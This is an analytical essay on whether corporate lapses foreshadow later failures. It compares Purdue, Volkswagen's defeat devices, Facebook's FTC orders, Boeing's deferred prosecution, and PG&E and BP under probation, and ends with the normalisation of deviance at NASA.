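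The two cases match less closely in what the company did. The 2007 case was about false claims to doctors, and no such claims were among the charges in 2020. The integrity agreement may have reduced such claims, although the government alleged that Purdue still trained its representatives to deflect doctors' worries about addiction by talking about "dependence" and "tolerance". But on the day of the 2007 plea, before anyone knew of the second offence, Peter Keisler, a senior Justice Department official, described the first more broadly, saying that Purdue had "put its desire to sell OxyContin above the interests of the public". That description fits the 2020 admissions very well, though prosecutors could say much the same of most companies they convict for fraudulent marketing.

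There is plenty of evidence of cost pressure after 2010. The fall in sales showed that Purdue would have lost a lot of money by refusing to profit from suspicious doctors. Purdue did introduce the tablet that caused the fall and withdraw the old one, which counts somewhat in its favour, but the $3.9 billion forecast suggests that its managers had not expected to lose so much.

As for earlier warnings, the integrity agreement's policies on sales bonuses and speaking fees show that officials in 2007 knew how Purdue might offend again. Such policies are common in agreements with drug companies, though, so they may reflect worries about the industry more than about Purdue. Levinson's statement suggests that he expected the agreement to work. Other drug makers, wholesalers and pharmacies have also paid large settlements over opioids, which AP puts at more than $50 billion altogether, Purdue's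 included. If so many companies in the trade behaved badly, Purdue's record did less to mark it out. (Whether convicted companies usually offend again is a separate question.)

Someone reading the 2007 plea would have been right to expect more trouble over OxyContin, but at least some of the failures behind the 2020 plea were already happening when prosecutors settled the first case. In 2003, for example, a Purdue employee pointed out a doctor who prescribed about twice as much as anyone else in his group. The company reviewed him in 2004, when it had reports that he was under investigation, but left him off Region Zero until 2013. The 2020 charges probably start in May 2007 because the earlier deal had settled what came before, not because Purdue's conduct changed that month.

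## Did Volkswagen and Facebook repeat offences for which they had already been sanctioned?

Like Purdue, which pleaded guilty twice over the same drug, thirteen years apart, Volkswagen and Facebook each faced legal action twice over what sounds like the same offence. In 1974 Volkswagen paid a penalty over "defeat devices" that switched off the pollution controls in its cars, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty over defeat devices in its diesels. In 2011 Facebook (now Meta) settled charges that it had misled people about who could see their information, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had broken that settlement. Volkswagen decided to cheat with diesels more than thirty years after its first penalty, whereas Facebook continued much the same practice while under an order meant to restrain it.

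### Volkswagen's temperature switches

Before selling a new model in the United States, a carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). To get one, it must submit the results of a standard laboratory test and describe every part that senses conditions such as temperature or speed and adjusts the emission controls in response. Many of these parts are legitimate. Under the legal definition given in Volkswagen's 2017 plea agreement with the Justice Department, a part is a defeat device if it makes the emission controls less effective in ordinary driving without an accepted reason, such as protecting the vehicle from damage or helping the engine to start.

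Some 1973 Volkswagens used a simple temperature switch as the sensing part. International Business Times' *Volkswagen Scandal 2015* (2015) cites a letter in which William Ruckelshaus, then head of the EPA, said the switches turned the emission controls on between 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit, the standard range for the test, and off at other temperatures. The Daily Herald's *Carmakers cheating on emissions almost as old as pollution tests* mentions the controls shutting off only at low temperatures. In both accounts, a car could pass the test in a warm laboratory and pollute more in cold weather.

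The EPA learned of the switches partly because Volkswagen reported them. According to Gardella and Brunker, reporting for NBC News, the EPA told carmakers in a July 1972 letter to declare such devices on their 1973 models, and the agency later said that Volkswagen did not respond. Volkswagen declared the devices on its 1974 models, and the EPA refused to certify them. The company acknowledged only after that refusal that it had already sold about 25,000 vehicles with the switches.

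The government took Volkswagen to court, and in March 1974 the company settled for $120,000 without admitting wrongdoing. A spokesman said the EPA objected only to how Volkswagen had described the devices in its reports. He called it "a matter of questionable significance".

### The diesel software

In 1998 the United States set much stricter limits on nitrogen oxides, pollutants that damage the lungs, and carmakers had to meet them in full by the 2007 model year. The EPA puts the old limit for diesel cars at 1.25 grams per mile and the new limit for Volkswagen's diesel Jetta at 0.07 grams, but warns that the two are hard to compare directly. According to the Congressional Research Service, some of those involved doubted in 1999 that diesel cars could meet the new standards. The EPA and some carmakers, however, expected new emission controls to work.

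In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers were designing a 2.0-litre diesel engine for the American market, and their supervisors realised that the engineers could not make one that both met the emissions limit and attracted enough buyers. Volkswagen agreed to this account in its plea, which does not attribute the problem to a tight budget or deadline. The company may therefore have been able to build a legal diesel, but not one that it thought would sell well.

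The trade-off is easier to see in the larger 3.0-litre engine, which Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi designed. Its emission controls injected AdBlue, a mixture of urea and water, into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. Injecting enough of it in everyday driving would have required more frequent garage visits and a bigger tank, which would have taken space from the boot. Audi's engineers avoided both by programming the car to inject less AdBlue when no test was under way.

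The American emissions test runs a car on rollers (a dynamometer) through published patterns of speeding up and slowing down. Software in the 2.0-litre engine detected these patterns and kept the emission controls working properly during the test. On the road it switched to a mode in which the controls did much less, and the car emitted up to 35 times the nitrogen oxide limit.

Volkswagen's engineers had taken the idea from Audi. In May 2006 one of them warned colleagues by email that Audi's software was "pure" cycle-beating, designed only to beat the test, and that they could not use it in that form for the American engine. Junior engineers, backed by their supervisors, objected again that autumn. In November they explained the software to the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand, who told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught.

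In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the software was leaving some cars in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They decided to have the cars start in road mode and switch to test mode only when the software detected a test. To make detection more reliable, they had the software check whether the steering wheel was being turned, because it stays still on a dynamometer. Some engineers objected to this too, but a senior supervisor approved it in April 2013. Volkswagen then used maintenance visits to install the change in cars already on the road, and told their owners it was an improvement.

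### How the scheme came out

In March 2014 Volkswagen employees learned of a West Virginia University study that had measured the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. Two of them, both Volkswagens, emitted up to about 40 times the limit. The California Air Resources Board, which certifies cars for sale in that state, worked with the EPA and repeatedly asked Volkswagen to explain. A group of Volkswagen supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. In April 2014 staff showed one of them what the fines per vehicle might be if regulators found out.

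For more than a year Volkswagen's employees gave false explanations for the cars' emissions, such as driving patterns. The regulators then threatened not to certify the company's 2016 models. In August 2015 supervisors approved a script that kept the software secret from the California board, but one employee disobeyed at the meeting and revealed that some cars treated their emissions differently on a dynamometer. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device on 3 September, and the EPA made the case public on 18 September. Meanwhile, about 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents, many of which the company later recovered.

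Audi denied the problem for longer with its 3.0-litre engine, which emitted up to nine times the limit, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In March 2015 its employees told the California board that this engine did not have the smaller engine's problem, and the board approved the next year's models the following day. Audi admitted in November that the engine had a defeat device.

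In March 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* lists a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, and puts the number of American vehicles involved at about 590,000. The Congressional Research Service notes that Volkswagen had already agreed to a partial settlement of $14.7 billion in June 2016, and that the software used to cheat the tests was reportedly in 11 million vehicles worldwide.

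### Facebook's 2011 settlement

In November 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, announced an eight-count complaint against Facebook. The first count, the most important for what came later, concerned Facebook's promise that people could restrict their information to a limited audience, such as "Only Friends". The FTC charged that when a person did so, other companies' apps used by their friends could still collect the person's birthday, home town, workplace, status updates, photos and videos.

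In other counts, the FTC charged that Facebook had changed its privacy settings without telling people something important about the changes. The FTC also charged that people's photos and videos had remained accessible after they deleted their accounts, and that Facebook had falsely claimed to comply with a set of rules for transferring data from Europe. *Facebook's 2011 FTC Consent Order*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, lists the last two charges.

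Under the consent order, Facebook could not misrepresent the privacy or security of users' information. It had to get users' express consent before making changes that overrode their privacy choices, block access to material within 30 days of a user deleting it, and run a full privacy programme. It also had to hire outside auditors to check the programme every two years for twenty years, according to Mondaq's *Facebook Settles FTC Privacy Charges*. The FTC did not fine Facebook. FTC chairman Jon Leibowitz said the company was "obligated to keep the promises about privacy" it had made to its users (FTC).

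The commission finalized the order in August 2012. One commissioner, J. Thomas Rosch, dissented, partly because he worried that the order might not clearly cover every representation made on Facebook (FTC, 2012).

### The quiz app

Apps on Facebook could still collect information about their users' friends. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, used a personality quiz app to do this, and the data went to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. A few hundred thousand people installed the app, but Facebook later estimated that the information of up to 87 million people might have been affected.

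Facebook had a business reason to keep allowing this access. Apps gave people more to do on the site, and information about friends made it much easier for developers to build apps that spread from person to person. Some developers also bought advertising. In 2019 a majority of the commissioners wrote that Facebook had allowed "financial considerations" to affect how it enforced its rules on developers, which breached its duty under the order to run a reasonable privacy programme (FTC (2019)).

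Facebook moved to stop apps from collecting data on users' friends before most people had heard of the problem. In April 2014 it announced that new apps would no longer get this data, a real restriction that probably hurt its relations with developers. But it let existing apps, including Kogan's, continue for another year, which was easier for Facebook but left friends' data available to them during the period that mattered.

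The company learned of the transfer to Cambridge Analytica no later than December 2015, when the Guardian reported it. Facebook removed the app and asked those involved to confirm that they had deleted the data, but it did not tell the people affected until 2018, after new press reports caused a scandal. Journalists, not the auditors the order required, exposed the quiz app.

What senior managers knew in the meantime is still disputed. Kint (2026), in *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement*, describes a transcript of Mark Zuckerberg's 2019 testimony to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. It shows that Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had deleted a reference to Cambridge Analytica from his prepared remarks for a 2017 video. Kint is a critic of the company, and people cut sentences from speeches for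 many reasons, but the deleted reference does suggest that somebody at Facebook thought the firm worth mentioning months before the scandal.

Others besides Cambridge Analytica also received Facebook users' data. After the scandal, Facebook investigated the apps on its platform. According to Kint, its internal report, which the company fought to keep sealed, showed that tens of thousands of developers associated with countries such as China, Russia and Iran had been able to access users' data. This doesn't prove that they misused it, but it makes it hard to treat the quiz app as a single developer's trick.

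### The 2019 penalty and the cases since

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had deceived its users in breach of the 2012 order. The penalty was the largest ever imposed on a company for violating consumers' privacy, almost 20 times the previous record (FTC). The FTC also alleged a new deception about phone numbers that users had provided for security. The new order required Facebook to set up an independent privacy committee on its board (FTC).

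Facebook settled these charges, and no court ruled on whether it had broken the order. When the scandal broke in 2018, the company denied breaking it and said it had respected people's privacy settings. In return for the settlement, the FTC agreed to drop any allegations that Facebook or its officers had violated the 2012 order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Facebook's $5 Billion Privacy Settlement with the Federal Trade Commission* (2019).

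The commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two. Of the two dissenters, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter would have preferred to take Facebook and Zuckerberg to court. The other, Rohit Chopra, argued in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019) that the violations were "a direct result" of the company's advertising business, which makes money by tracking what people do. He accused Facebook of allowing "pay-for-play data harvesting" by developers, and he thought Cambridge Analytica's methods were a small-scale version of Facebook's own. If he was right, another breach was likely once the first order left that business unchanged, and a larger fine would not make the next one much less likely.

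On the same day as the FTC settlement, Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle the SEC's charges that it had misled investors about the risk of data misuse. Users later won a $725 million settlement. In July 2025 shareholders suing Zuckerberg and other current and former directors settled after the first day of trial. They wanted the directors to reimburse the company for an estimated $8 billion or more in fines and legal costs (NewsNation's *Settlement reached in investors' lawsuit against Zuckerberg, other Meta leaders*). Kint puts the shareholder settlement at $190 million. The same month, an appeals court revived a case brought by the District of Columbia.

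In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle states' claims that it had harmed children, in a deal that also resolved claims over Cambridge Analytica (Georgia Attorney General's Office, *Carr Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History*, 2026). The Cambridge Analytica part is worth $459 million (Legal Tech Monitor, *Meta Quietly Resolves Cambridge Analytica Claims as Part of Child Safety Settlement*, 2026). It covers 46 states and two territories, which also gave up future claims, even those based on facts they do not yet know. A federal judge approved the wider deal on the day it was announced (Atkins, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*, 2026). The settlement does not establish who at the company knew what.

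### How alike were the offences?

Volkswagen's 1974 lapse counts as small because the fine was tiny, the case involved 25,000 vehicles, and the company treated it as a matter of paperwork. The EPA took it more seriously, refusing to certify the next year's cars and having the government sue. Facebook's 2011 settlement carried no fine, but the alleged offence was not small, since the charges were about deceiving people on a site with hundreds of millions of users.

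The two Volkswagen cases share more than a legal label, although a temperature switch has little in common with software that checks the steering wheel. Someone describing the 1974 case without knowing about the diesels might well have written that Volkswagen had failed to tell the EPA about a part that weakened the emission controls outside test conditions, and that description fits the diesels very well. The greater difference is in how the company behaved. In 1973 Volkswagen itself declared the switches on its next year's models, though late, while the diesel engineers and their supervisors hid the software for about nine years.

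A bigger problem is that the 1974 settlement came about 32 years before Volkswagen chose to use the diesel software, and 41 years before the EPA exposed it. Senior engineers from 1973 had probably retired by 2006. James Liang, an engineer who worked on the software and later pleaded guilty, joined Volkswagen's diesel department in 1983, according to his plea agreement with the Justice Department. The engine was also new, and the method of cheating came from recent Audi software. The federal sentencing guidelines stop counting similar misconduct after ten years at most, so they would have excluded the 1974 case, which was more than three times that old.

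An old penalty could still be informative if some habit had lasted at the company, such as treating American emission tests as a formality. That is possible, since companies pass habits on to new staff. But no evidence has emerged that anybody working on the diesels in 2006 knew about the switches in the 1974 case. Carmakers also face a constant temptation to cheat because they know the test conditions in advance, and the EPA has caught other manufacturers with defeat devices since the 1970s. The 1974 case may therefore be better evidence about the industry than about Volkswagen.

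In a more recent case that gets much less attention, Volkswagen's American subsidiary agreed in June 2005 to pay $1.1 million for being slow to report and fix defective oxygen sensors, part of the emission controls, in at least 329,000 cars (EPA, *2005 Volkswagen of America Settlement*). Customers had made many warranty claims over the sensors in the winter of 1999–2000, but Volkswagen did not tell the EPA until June 2001. By then the agency had found excess emissions in a randomly chosen car, according to Environmental Protection's *Volkswagen agrees to pay more than $1 million for Clean Air Act violation* (2005).

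That settlement came eleven months before the engineer's email about cycle-beating. It was small, involved the same regulator and the same kind of harm, and showed that Volkswagen could delay reporting bad news about emissions. This makes it better evidence than the 1974 case, but still not very strong. Reporting a cracked sensor late is quite different from designing a car to cheat, and engineers in Germany, not the American subsidiary, made the decision about the software.

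The hazard in Facebook's two cases was almost identical. The first count in 2011 described apps taking information about people through their friends, and the quiz app did the same while the order was still in force and Zuckerberg still ran the company. This makes the 2011 complaint much stronger evidence than Volkswagen's old penalty, but of something less surprising. The 2011 case exposed a practice that Facebook had not fully given up, so it need not have shown anything deeper about the company's character. The same was true of Purdue's case.

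Both histories contain good evidence of commercial pressure. Volkswagen admitted that its diesel supervisors knew they could not sell the cars if they told regulators the truth. The evidence on Facebook is weaker in form because the company settled the charges without a trial. But although the majority of commissioners and Chopra disagreed about the remedy, they agreed that money had influenced how Facebook treated developers.

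The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called Volkswagen a "recidivist" and mentioned the 1974 fine in *Volkswagen Emissions Defeat Devices Violate EPA Emissions Rules* (2015). But that statement is dated 21 September, three days after the EPA announced the diesel case, and nobody seems to have drawn the connection earlier. The people who doubted in 1999 that diesels could meet the new limits came closer to a useful warning, because their doubt would have led a regulator to ask how Volkswagen had met them. For Facebook, the regulator had published a description of the hazard more than two years before the quiz app began collecting data.

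Facebook's case also differs because letting apps collect personal details such as birthdays did not kill anyone, and a company that is careless with its users' data might still run a refinery well. Volkswagen's diesel exhaust is closer to a physical danger, although its victims cannot be identified individually. Facebook's record bears mainly on whether a company keeps a promise when doing so would annoy its business partners and reduce its revenue. It is unusually good evidence on that narrower question because the promise was written down, a regulator could punish a breach, and outside auditors were supposed to be checking.

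## What happened when firms with safety offences were put on probation or under deferred prosecution?

Facebook's order made the company's later conduct easier to judge, because Facebook had agreed in writing what it would do. Courts and prosecutors have placed similar conditions on Boeing, PG&E and BP after offences involving safety. Their later conduct is better evidence than most of the earlier histories contain. The original lapse is not in dispute, because the company has admitted it or a jury has convicted the company. The conditions were set before the later conduct, so nobody can invent a resemblance between the two after a disaster. Somebody outside the company is also supposed to check whether it meets the conditions.

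These cases can show whether a company with a proven offence behaves better when it knows that another could bring a heavier penalty. The original offences were too serious for the cases to show whether small lapses foreshadow large failures.

### Boeing's deferred prosecution

Boeing signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement on 7 January 2021. The Justice Department's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024) lists $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines, $500 million for the families of the dead and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. The penalty equalled the amount Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training. Boeing also promised a compliance programme to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations. If it kept its promises, prosecutors would ask the court to dismiss the charge six months after the term ended.

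Prosecutors did not require Boeing to have an independent monitor, an outsider who checks a company's compliance and reports to the government. According to the legal news service PubKGroup, they decided against one because they blamed the fraud on particular employees. As a result, Boeing's compliance was checked less closely than it could have been.

On 5 January 2024, two days before Boeing's deferred prosecution agreement was due to end, the door plug came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. On 14 May prosecutors told the court in a letter that Boeing had breached the agreement. They did not mention the accident in the letter, as MPR News' *DOJ says Boeing broke deal that avoided prosecution after 2 fatal* (2024) noted, or in the longer explanation they filed in July. Paul Cassell, a lawyer for some of the crash victims' families, argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit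 Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* that the accident exposed Boeing's failure to keep its safety promises. The accident probably did make prosecutors look harder, but their stated objections were to how Boeing ran its factories in general.

One of the prosecutors' objections concerned work done out of sequence. Boeing's instructions set the order of the steps in building an aircraft. If workers miss a step, it has to be done later, when it is harder and may mean removing parts already in place. Between 2021 and 2023, Boeing identified out-of-sequence work in its own risk assessments as something that could lead it to deliver an unairworthy aircraft. Prosecutors concluded that senior executives had still put moving aircraft through the factories ahead of reducing such work. If the prosecutors were right, Boeing accepted this risk while under the agreement.

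Prosecutors also objected to Boeing's records. Workers are supposed to log each part they remove so that someone checks that it goes back properly, and Boeing received numerous reports of unlogged removals. Mechanics and inspectors have to stamp each job as complete. Boeing received hundreds of reports of improper stamping, and in about April 2024 it told prosecutors of false stamps at its 787 factory in South Carolina. The employees involved had not understood the stamping policy. The number of reports is hard to interpret, because a company will receive more reports if its staff feel free to make them.

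Quartz reported that Boeing replied that it had honoured the agreement. In a later brief to an appeals court, Boeing (2025) said it had disputed the finding of breach. No court tested that finding, because the agreement left the decision to the department alone. The July explanation also included a note that its views were the prosecutors' own. A declared breach is therefore weaker evidence than a conviction.

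Prosecutors also credited Boeing with considerable improvements, including new rules and training on being open with regulators, which directly addressed the fraud over MCAS. The gaps they found were in production. In January 2021, the 2015 settlement, which had also covered false records, would have been more useful than the fraud charge for predicting how Boeing would fall short of its new promises.

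In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, partly over the Alaska Airlines accident and partly because Boeing had interfered with the independence of safety officials, according to Reuters (2026). The FAA had tried to prevent such interference in the 2015 settlement and had penalised Boeing for it in 2021.

### How Boeing avoided a conviction

The breach exposed Boeing to prosecution. Fortune (2024) reported that some of the families asked the department in June 2024 to seek a fine of nearly $25 billion. The department instead agreed that Boeing would plead guilty to the original charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA.

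Judge Reed O'Connor, who was handling the case in Texas, rejected the plea agreement on 5 December 2024. He thought it was against the public interest, partly because he understood it to let Boeing veto the choice of monitor. After Donald Trump returned to the presidency, the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea. In May 2025 it signed a non-prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors promise not to pursue a company that accepts certain conditions, and asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge.

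| | Deferred prosecution, 2021 | Plea agreement, 2024 (rejected) | Non-prosecution, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | No | Yes, with three years' probation | No |
| Fine | $243.6 million | $487.2 million, less the $243.6 million already paid | A further $243.6 million |
| For the families | $500 million | Whatever the court ordered | A further $444.5 million |
| Compliance, safety and quality spending | Programme required | At least $455 million | $455 million |
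| Outside check | No independent monitor | Monitor selected by the government | Consultant selected by Boeing |

Boeing's 2025 deal included the same fine and compliance spending as the rejected plea agreement, but not the conviction, probation or independent monitor.

The department argued that the deal secured immediate benefits and avoided the uncertainty of a trial, and it cited Boeing's progress on compliance and closer supervision by the FAA. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), O'Connor found little of this persuasive. The department had once insisted that Boeing could not reform without an independent monitor, but now it proposed to let the company choose its own consultant. O'Connor called the risk of losing at trial "unserious", because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed an admission of every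 element of the offence. Prosecutors cited Mark Forkner's acquittal, but O'Connor replied that Forkner had argued in his defence that he was a scapegoat for the company's wider failures.

He dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025, although he thought the agreement failed to secure the accountability needed to keep the flying public safe. Binding precedent required him to presume that prosecutors were acting in good faith and barred him from refusing a dismissal just because he disagreed about the public interest.

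The families Cassell represented argued that Boeing was buying its way out of a conviction and would not change without a real monitor. Boeing's lawyer told the appeals court that more than 60 other families supported the deal, according to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP. Boeing said the misconduct had been serious but limited, and that it had since changed its leadership and created a permanent safety committee on its board.

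Cassell's clients also had an older complaint, that the department had negotiated the 2021 agreement without consulting the families. In February 2020 the department had told a representative of some of them that Boeing was not under criminal investigation, a statement it later blamed on an internal miscommunication. O'Connor ruled that the department had broken the Crime Victims' Rights Act, which entitles victims to confer with prosecutors, but that he had no power to change the agreement. In December 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, told the families it was too early for the court to intervene.

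In March 2026, the Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that Boeing's breach had ended the 2021 agreement, so the families' challenge to it was moot. The judges also found that the department had consulted the families adequately about the 2025 deal, and that the Act gave the court no power to review the dismissal itself. The families asked the full court to reconsider, complaining of a "mootness" loophole that companies could exploit, according to Chiem (2026), in *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*. The court refused on 22 May and issued an amended opinion, and its ruling took final effect in June, as shown in the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. The families' complaint has some force, since on this reasoning victims can no longer challenge an agreement once the company breaks it. But the breach also exposes the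 company to prosecution, and the judges held that prosecutors could still revive the charge if Boeing broke the 2025 agreement.

Weak deterrence may explain Boeing's failure to reform its factories as much as settled habits do. Prosecutors threatened the company with a conviction, found that it had broken its promises and then stopped seeking one. The breach still cost Boeing about $1.1 billion, but $455 million of that was spending on its own programmes. A company that expects to negotiate such an outcome has less reason to slow production to comply with an agreement.

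### Pacific Gas and Electric's probation

PG&E's probation should have been stricter than Boeing's agreement, because PG&E had a criminal conviction and a federal judge, William Alsup, was supervising it. The Camp Fire came less than two years into the probation, so PG&E committed a far worse crime while on probation than the ones that had put it there.

Most of the decisions behind the fire were years old when the probation began, so it could show only whether PG&E would look for weaknesses in its power lines after being convicted over its gas pipelines. The company did not find the worn hook in time, but there was no obvious reason for the compliance programme required by its sentence to start with power lines.

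A new sentence for breaking probation was hardly a threat to PG&E. The company could not go to prison, its fine was capped at $3 million, and it was already serving the longest probation the law allows. Its probation ended in January 2022 because the five years were up, which is not evidence that the company had reformed.

### BP's three probations

BP's first probation in Alaska shows that supervision can reveal problems a supervisor may have little power to fix. In 2000 a court fined BP $500,000 for not promptly reporting a contractor's illegal dumping, and put it on probation for five years. BP also had to create a national environmental management programme, which cost at least $40 million, according to the Anchorage Daily News. A BP official told the judge that the company was committed to making sure this never happened again.

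Jeanne Pascal, a lawyer at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), worked on debarment, the exclusion of offenders from government contracts. *BP's Long, Ugly History of Profit Over Safety*, by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, quotes ProPublica's account of her dealings with BP. In the early 2000s many workers, mostly in Alaska, told her they feared corrosion would cause a fatal blast. She demanded that BP investigate, and in late 2004 BP's lawyers at Vinson & Elkins showed the EPA their review, which dismissed many of the workers' concerns.

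Pascal still thought an accident was inevitable. She took her worries to the EPA's criminal investigators and then to the Justice Department. An FBI agent travelled to the oilfield but found no grounds for a prosecution, and officials told her that the government could not intervene until there had been a crime or an accident. Meanwhile the probation had run out, so she had lost most of her leverage.

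The Anchorage Daily News describes BP as still on probation when the corrosion problems came to light. The two accounts are consistent if this refers to the warnings of 2001 and 2004 rather than the big leak of March 2006, since a five-year term that began in 2000 would normally have ended in 2005.

Pascal's case is unusually good evidence that safety lapses can foreshadow disasters, because she knew BP's record and correctly expected its Alaskan pipelines to fail. She told her story to ProPublica after the Deepwater Horizon blowout, which may have affected her account, but she said she had taken documents to two government departments before the Alaskan leak. ProPublica also reported that by late 2009 she was warning BP's executives that another disaster was likely, but this warning was much less specific and was not about a well in the Gulf of Mexico in particular.

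BP pleaded guilty over the 2006 leak and received three more years of probation. A BP vice president told the judge that the corrosion problems were "out of character". In November 2009, during the new term, an over-pressurised BP pipeline in the same region spilled 46,000 gallons of oil and water. An attempt to revoke the probation over this spill failed.

In March 2009 BP also began three years of probation in Texas, with a $50 million fine, over the Texas City refinery explosion. Seven months later federal workplace safety inspectors found that BP had not corrected 270 earlier violations at the refinery, and they found 439 new ones. They fined BP $87 million, the largest fine in their agency's history, and BP appealed. But BP said it had spent more than $1 billion on improvements and hired more safety staff, and a spokeswoman for the steelworkers' union said it had "worked hard" at its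 refineries.

BP subsidiaries were therefore on probation in two states when the Deepwater Horizon exploded in April 2010. Neither probation covered the well. Mary Barnes, BP's probation officer in Alaska, said the Gulf spill would not lead to revocation because a different subsidiary was involved. That is a fair rule for punishment, since one subsidiary's staff may know nothing of another's offences. But the investigators of the Texas City explosion had traced its causes to BP's management in London. If they were right, the courts were supervising the subsidiaries that had already failed but not the management they shared with the drilling business.

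### Counting repeat offenders

These three companies appear here because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often supervised companies offend again. Reliable figures are scarce, and the Justice Department's count of agreements that ended successfully mainly reflects whether prosecutors were satisfied.

The share of corporate criminal settlements that involve a company with an earlier settlement does not show how often companies reoffend. In a hypothetical case where 1,000 companies have settled in the past and 20 of them are among the 100 that settle this year, previous offenders make up a fifth of this year's cases, but only 2 per cent of previous offenders have settled again.

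Company size also distorts such a count. BP subsidiaries had three environmental convictions in about two decades, but BP ran oilfields, pipelines and refineries, and a company with one small plant has far fewer chances to break the law. A fair comparison would adjust for the number of sites or workers, or for the amount of hazardous work each company does.

Inspectors also check companies with a record more closely, which can make those companies look worse than others whose conduct is much the same. Inspectors found 709 violations at Texas City partly because they went back to check on BP after a fatal explosion. A refinery they had no reason to revisit might have had nearly as many problems that nobody counted.

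Counts of declared breaches, by contrast, probably understate how often companies break their agreements. The prosecutors who negotiated an agreement usually decide whether the company has broken it, and declaring a breach commits them to more work and possibly a trial. A low count could mean that most companies comply, or that prosecutors overlook all but the worst failures. In Boeing's case, prosecutors spent eighteen months on the consequences of a declared breach and then had the charge dismissed, which gives other prosecutors little encouragement to declare one.

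## How could a small lapse be connected to a later, costlier one?

PG&E, BP and, according to prosecutors, Boeing all failed again while under supervision. To judge which small lapses are worth worrying about, we still have to work out what connects one failure to the next.

A common cause, such as a thin budget, may produce both the small lapse and the large failure. People may conclude from a harmless lapse that a rule is stricter than it needs to be, and depart further from it next time. Managers may break rules whenever they benefit from it. The two events may also be unrelated. Each possibility would leave different traces in a company's records, which can help us tell them apart.

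### A common cause

If a thin budget or a weak safety office causes lapses, several kinds should appear in the same part of the firm at about the same time, and they should become more common after cuts.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, reviews studies of large numbers of companies, which have consistently found that economic strain and lawbreaking go together. She also cites research in which senior managers' output and profit targets pressured people lower down to break rules. However, the large studies compare whole organisations, so they cannot show how anyone made a particular decision. They also do not show whether the strain that leads to late paperwork also leads to explosions. Vaughan adds that a fine can make matters worse by increasing the financial pressure on the company.

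BP's record is the best fit for the idea that a small lapse and a later, costlier one can both come from a company-wide problem. BP had serious lapses at Grangemouth, Texas City and Prudhoe Bay within about six years, and before the Deepwater Horizon blowout Carolyn Merritt had already named budget pressure as a factor in both Texas City and Prudhoe Bay. But money was probably not the whole cause, since BP's corrosion budget in Alaska was rising before the 2006 leaks. The idea fits Deepwater Horizon less well, because a company-wide problem should have shown up in BP's drilling record in the Gulf of Mexico, which was reportedly excellent.

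Facebook's two cases also seem to share a cause other than a shortage of money or staff. Rohit Chopra thought it was the company's advertising business. The other commissioners found that money influenced how Facebook enforced its rules, but that could equally describe a company weighing its options, and without a trial record we can't tell which is right. Either way, an outsider didn't need a privacy lapse to see how Facebook made its money.

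### How a departure becomes the standard

Vaughan calls the learning account the normalisation of deviance. She developed it from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew. Rubber seals called O-rings were meant to keep hot gas from escaping through the joints between segments of the shuttle's booster rockets, but one of the joints failed.

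Engineers had not predicted any damage to the boosters, but some came back from flights with eroded seals. Each time, the group responsible for the boosters first treated the damage as an increased risk. They looked for a cause, usually found one that seemed specific to that flight, and fixed it. They then concluded from tests and calculations that the seals could tolerate such damage, and officially classed the boosters as an "Acceptable Risk". When damage appeared again, they compared it with what they had already accepted. They came to tolerate more and more erosion through a series of decisions that each seemed reasonable.

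*A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) reports that engineers had found erosion on the main O-rings in 14 of the previous 24 missions, and in nine of the last ten. A manager later explained that because NASA expected erosion, it "was no longer considered an anomaly". These figures don't quite fit Vaughan's account, in which most launches had no booster anomalies and the damage seemed random. That may describe the early flights well, but by the last ten it must have been harder to see each case as a one-off.

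Vaughan thinks cost and schedule mattered a great deal. NASA had won support for the shuttle in Congress by promising that carrying satellites would largely pay for it, so the group was reluctant to stop flying for the long tests it needed. Outsiders also challenged each group's analysis in several layers of review, but the shuttle had 60 million parts and the reviewers could question only what the group showed them. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy", meaning that people in one part of a large organisation cannot see much of what happens in another, even when nobody is hiding anything.

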